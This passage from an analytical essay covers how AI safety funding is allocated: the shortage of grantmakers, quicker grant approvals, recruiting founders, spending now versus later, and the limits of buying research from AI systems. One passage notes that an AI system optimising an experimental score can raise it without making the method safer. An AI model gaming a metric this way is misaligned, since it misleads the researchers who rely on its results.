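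Coefficient's staff say that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At $30 million each, 30 to 60 grantmakers could direct $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Manifund's larger funders together expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so the existing grantmakers may have little capacity left.

The $30 million figure comes from an appeal for job applicants, and making the job sound important helps attract them. It is also much more than the average. If there were 30 to 60 grantmakers in 2025, the $560 million that the larger funders gave that year is $9 million to $19 million per grantmaker. If new donors bring another $10 billion a year, the field would need about 330 more grantmakers at $30 million each, or 100 at $100 million each.

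A grantmaker can place $100 million much faster in one large grant than in 200 small ones, so an understaffed funder has a reason to favour large grants even if large teams don't do better research. The recent rise in grant size may partly reflect the shortage of grantmakers, as well as the merits of projects like Resolution.

Hiring more grantmakers is difficult for much the same reason as hiring more researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, says people straight out of university have done well in general grantmaking jobs there. But Coefficient needs experienced managers before it can hire many of them. It often hires fewer people in a round than it planned.

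### Could known groups take the money now?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, doubted that the shortage of grantmakers was holding back money. In May 2026 he named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: METR; MATS; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; and Palisade Research and Apollo Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. He said these were only quick examples.

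Alexander also pointed out that SFF's evaluators, hired for a month or two, give out millions of dollars largely by judging which groups seem good and short of money. If this works, Coefficient could do the same without many new staff. Otherwise, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss individual groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still have a funding gap:

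- It may want money from other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient.
- It may have useful ways to spend more, but none good enough to compete with Coefficient's other options.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient cannot reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for Coefficient's staff to consider a larger grant.

Muehlhauser added that outsiders may not know about a large grant that Coefficient has just approved. Most of Alexander's five examples had already received money from Coefficient, generally within the previous year. Muehlhauser also said he knew of specific problems with some of SFF's grantees and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices.

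The reply partly supports Alexander, because the last two reasons on the list are delays caused by a lack of staff, and a quick top-up for a familiar group could shorten them. They disagree over the second reason, since Coefficient asks whether more money would do more good than its other grants, and Alexander was asking whether it would do some good.

The better choice depends on how long those other grants take to find. Suppose Coefficient's usual grants produce 10 units of value per million dollars, and a top-up would produce 7. If the staff can make a usual grant this month, they should. But if finding one would take another year, and the delay would reduce its value by 40%, it would produce only 6 units per million dollars, so the top-up would be better.

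Top-ups cannot solve the problem for long, however. Alexander's five examples would take $50 million in total, less than Coefficient commits in three weeks at its 2026 rate. Temporary evaluators who only read applications also could not fill gaps, which is slower work and would take up most of the new grantmakers' time.

### Faster decisions and new founders

To get more from its existing staff, Coefficient Giving now spends less time investigating each grant and typically requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

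Removing an approval step can be reasonable even if it lets through a few more bad grants. In the earlier example, each person has a 16% chance of approving a harmful project and an 84% chance of approving a good one. If two people must approve, about 3% of harmful projects and 71% of good ones go ahead. If a third must approve too, the figures fall to 0.4% and 59%. The third check would be worthwhile for a project that could do serious damage, but for an ordinary grant it mainly rejects good work.

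In practice, the second person usually relies on what the first one found, so the check is weaker than in the example. A 12-day investigation is also less likely to uncover a problem that takes time to notice, such as a founder who cannot manage people.

Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organisations. Through Project Tailwind, it is paying for successful founder referrals, recruiting talent scouts, contacting possible founders directly, and arranging pitch days and workshops with other groups. It wants entrepreneurs who would rather solve an important problem than make a large profit, and it thinks many suitable people work at leading AI companies.

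The scheme began in September 2026, so it is too early to judge its results. It will expand the field more if the founders it supports come from outside AI safety. Someone who leaves a company's safety team to start a non-profit may gain independence, but the company loses an experienced researcher who understood its models.

### Is money more useful now or in two years?

Coefficient Giving's argument that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years depends on how quickly organisations can grow. Suppose an organisation with 20 people can grow by at most 50% a year without serious disruption. If it starts growing now, it will have 45 people after two years and about 101 after four. If it waits two years for the money, it will have only 45 people after four years, however large the later grant is.

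This is an argument for building an organisation early, but it applies less to computing power. A group can often rent more within weeks, so a donor who postpones that part of the budget loses much less.

The argument also assumes that more money will follow. An organisation that grows to 101 people has to keep paying them, and if the expected donations do not arrive, it may have to lay off many of the staff it has just trained. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that nobody knows how much new money will come or when. Much of that money depends on the value of AI companies.

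Congress doubled the NIH's budget and then stopped increasing it, which left young scientists competing for too few positions. Coefficient could reduce the risk of this happening in AI safety by promising its grantees a minimum level of support for the years after they expand. It would have less to spend in 2026, but more of the people who joined the field that year might be able to stay.

Short timelines still favour spending now. If transformative AI is three years away, research that begins in two years has little time to influence it. A funder unsure about the timing can split its budget across timelines, as Coefficient Giving does with its staff. One team there plans for transformative AI within a few years, while others work on subjects that matter over a wider range of timelines.

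Funders have a reason to save some money for later, because AI systems may become able to do more of the research. If a task costs $1,000 of computing power today and $250 in two years, a dollar saved for that task will buy four times as much. The saved money would be most useful to organisations that already have people to direct the systems and judge their work, so the prospect of automation does not weaken the case for training people early.

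### Can money buy research from AI systems?

Automation could remove the limit on how quickly the research workforce grows. A new researcher may need two years of supervision, but a laboratory can run another copy of an AI model as soon as it has the computing power. Donors could then buy research labour directly, without raising salaries or waiting for people to change careers.

Current AI systems can do part of a researcher's job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies based on questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. AI agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A further test of one paper with a different company's model had a similar outcome.

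The result suggests that engineering is easier to automate than deciding what to test and interpreting the results, which is consistent with METR's finding that AI models could not design useful evaluations. But two cases are too few to show how often AI research fails, and researchers may judge a paper harshly if it approaches their question differently than they did.

If AI systems make research cheap to produce, checking it may become the scarce input. Suppose experts at a laboratory have H hours a week for checking, each result takes c hours, and a share p of the results are correct. The number of correct results they can confirm in a week is at most

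p × H / c

An expert who has 40 hours a week and needs four hours to check each AI-generated result can check ten a week. The expert will confirm five correct results if half of the ten are correct, but only one if a tenth are. Buying twice as many results would not help, because the expert has no time to check them. To confirm more, a laboratory would need more experts, quicker checks or an AI system that is right more often.

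This calculation assumes that the checks never fail. Suppose an AI system produces 100 results, of which ten are correct, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct results and 10% of the incorrect ones. The reviewer will accept nine of each, so half of the accepted results will be wrong. A company might rely on one of those incorrect results when deciding whether to release a model.

Some results are much easier to check. A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. Resolution argues that theoretical research is a good candidate for automation partly because there are more ways to confirm that an answer is right. An experiment may give the AI system only a score to improve, and the system can sometimes raise that score without making the underlying method safer.

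But a valid proof may still be about the wrong thing. For example, a theorem might show that a training method produces honest AI systems under assumptions that no real system meets. The people best able to notice such problems are often the experienced researchers who are also needed to supervise newcomers. A funder that pays for a large amount of automated research should therefore also pay for these researchers' time, or for better ways to check results without them.

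### Would automation favour large organisations?

Small organisations can use AI agents because companies generally charge for them by usage. If each attempt at a problem costs $500, a team of three could make 200 attempts with a $100,000 grant. Small teams may benefit most, since they can now do engineering that once required hiring more staff.

Even Resolution does not plan to train very large models. It wants computing power for small and medium-sized experiments and for running AI systems that help with theory. Several smaller groups could each afford some of this work, but they would lose the close contact between research areas that Resolution values.

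Large organisations have clearer advantages in other respects. They can afford the security that companies may require before giving access to private models, and they can employ specialists to keep many agents and experiments running. They may also have more experienced researchers to check the results. AI companies have the greatest advantage because they can use their newest models before anyone else.

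A funder could reduce these advantages by buying computing power and model access for many small groups at once. The groups could also share a team of reviewers. Neither step would give them access to a model that its developer refuses to share.

Computing power is convenient for a funder with a large budget and few staff, because a grantee can spend far more on it without hiring anyone. Coefficient Giving already encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. Because this makes it easier to spend money quickly, funders will need to count the results that experts have checked and the results that other researchers have been able to use before concluding that the field is moving faster.
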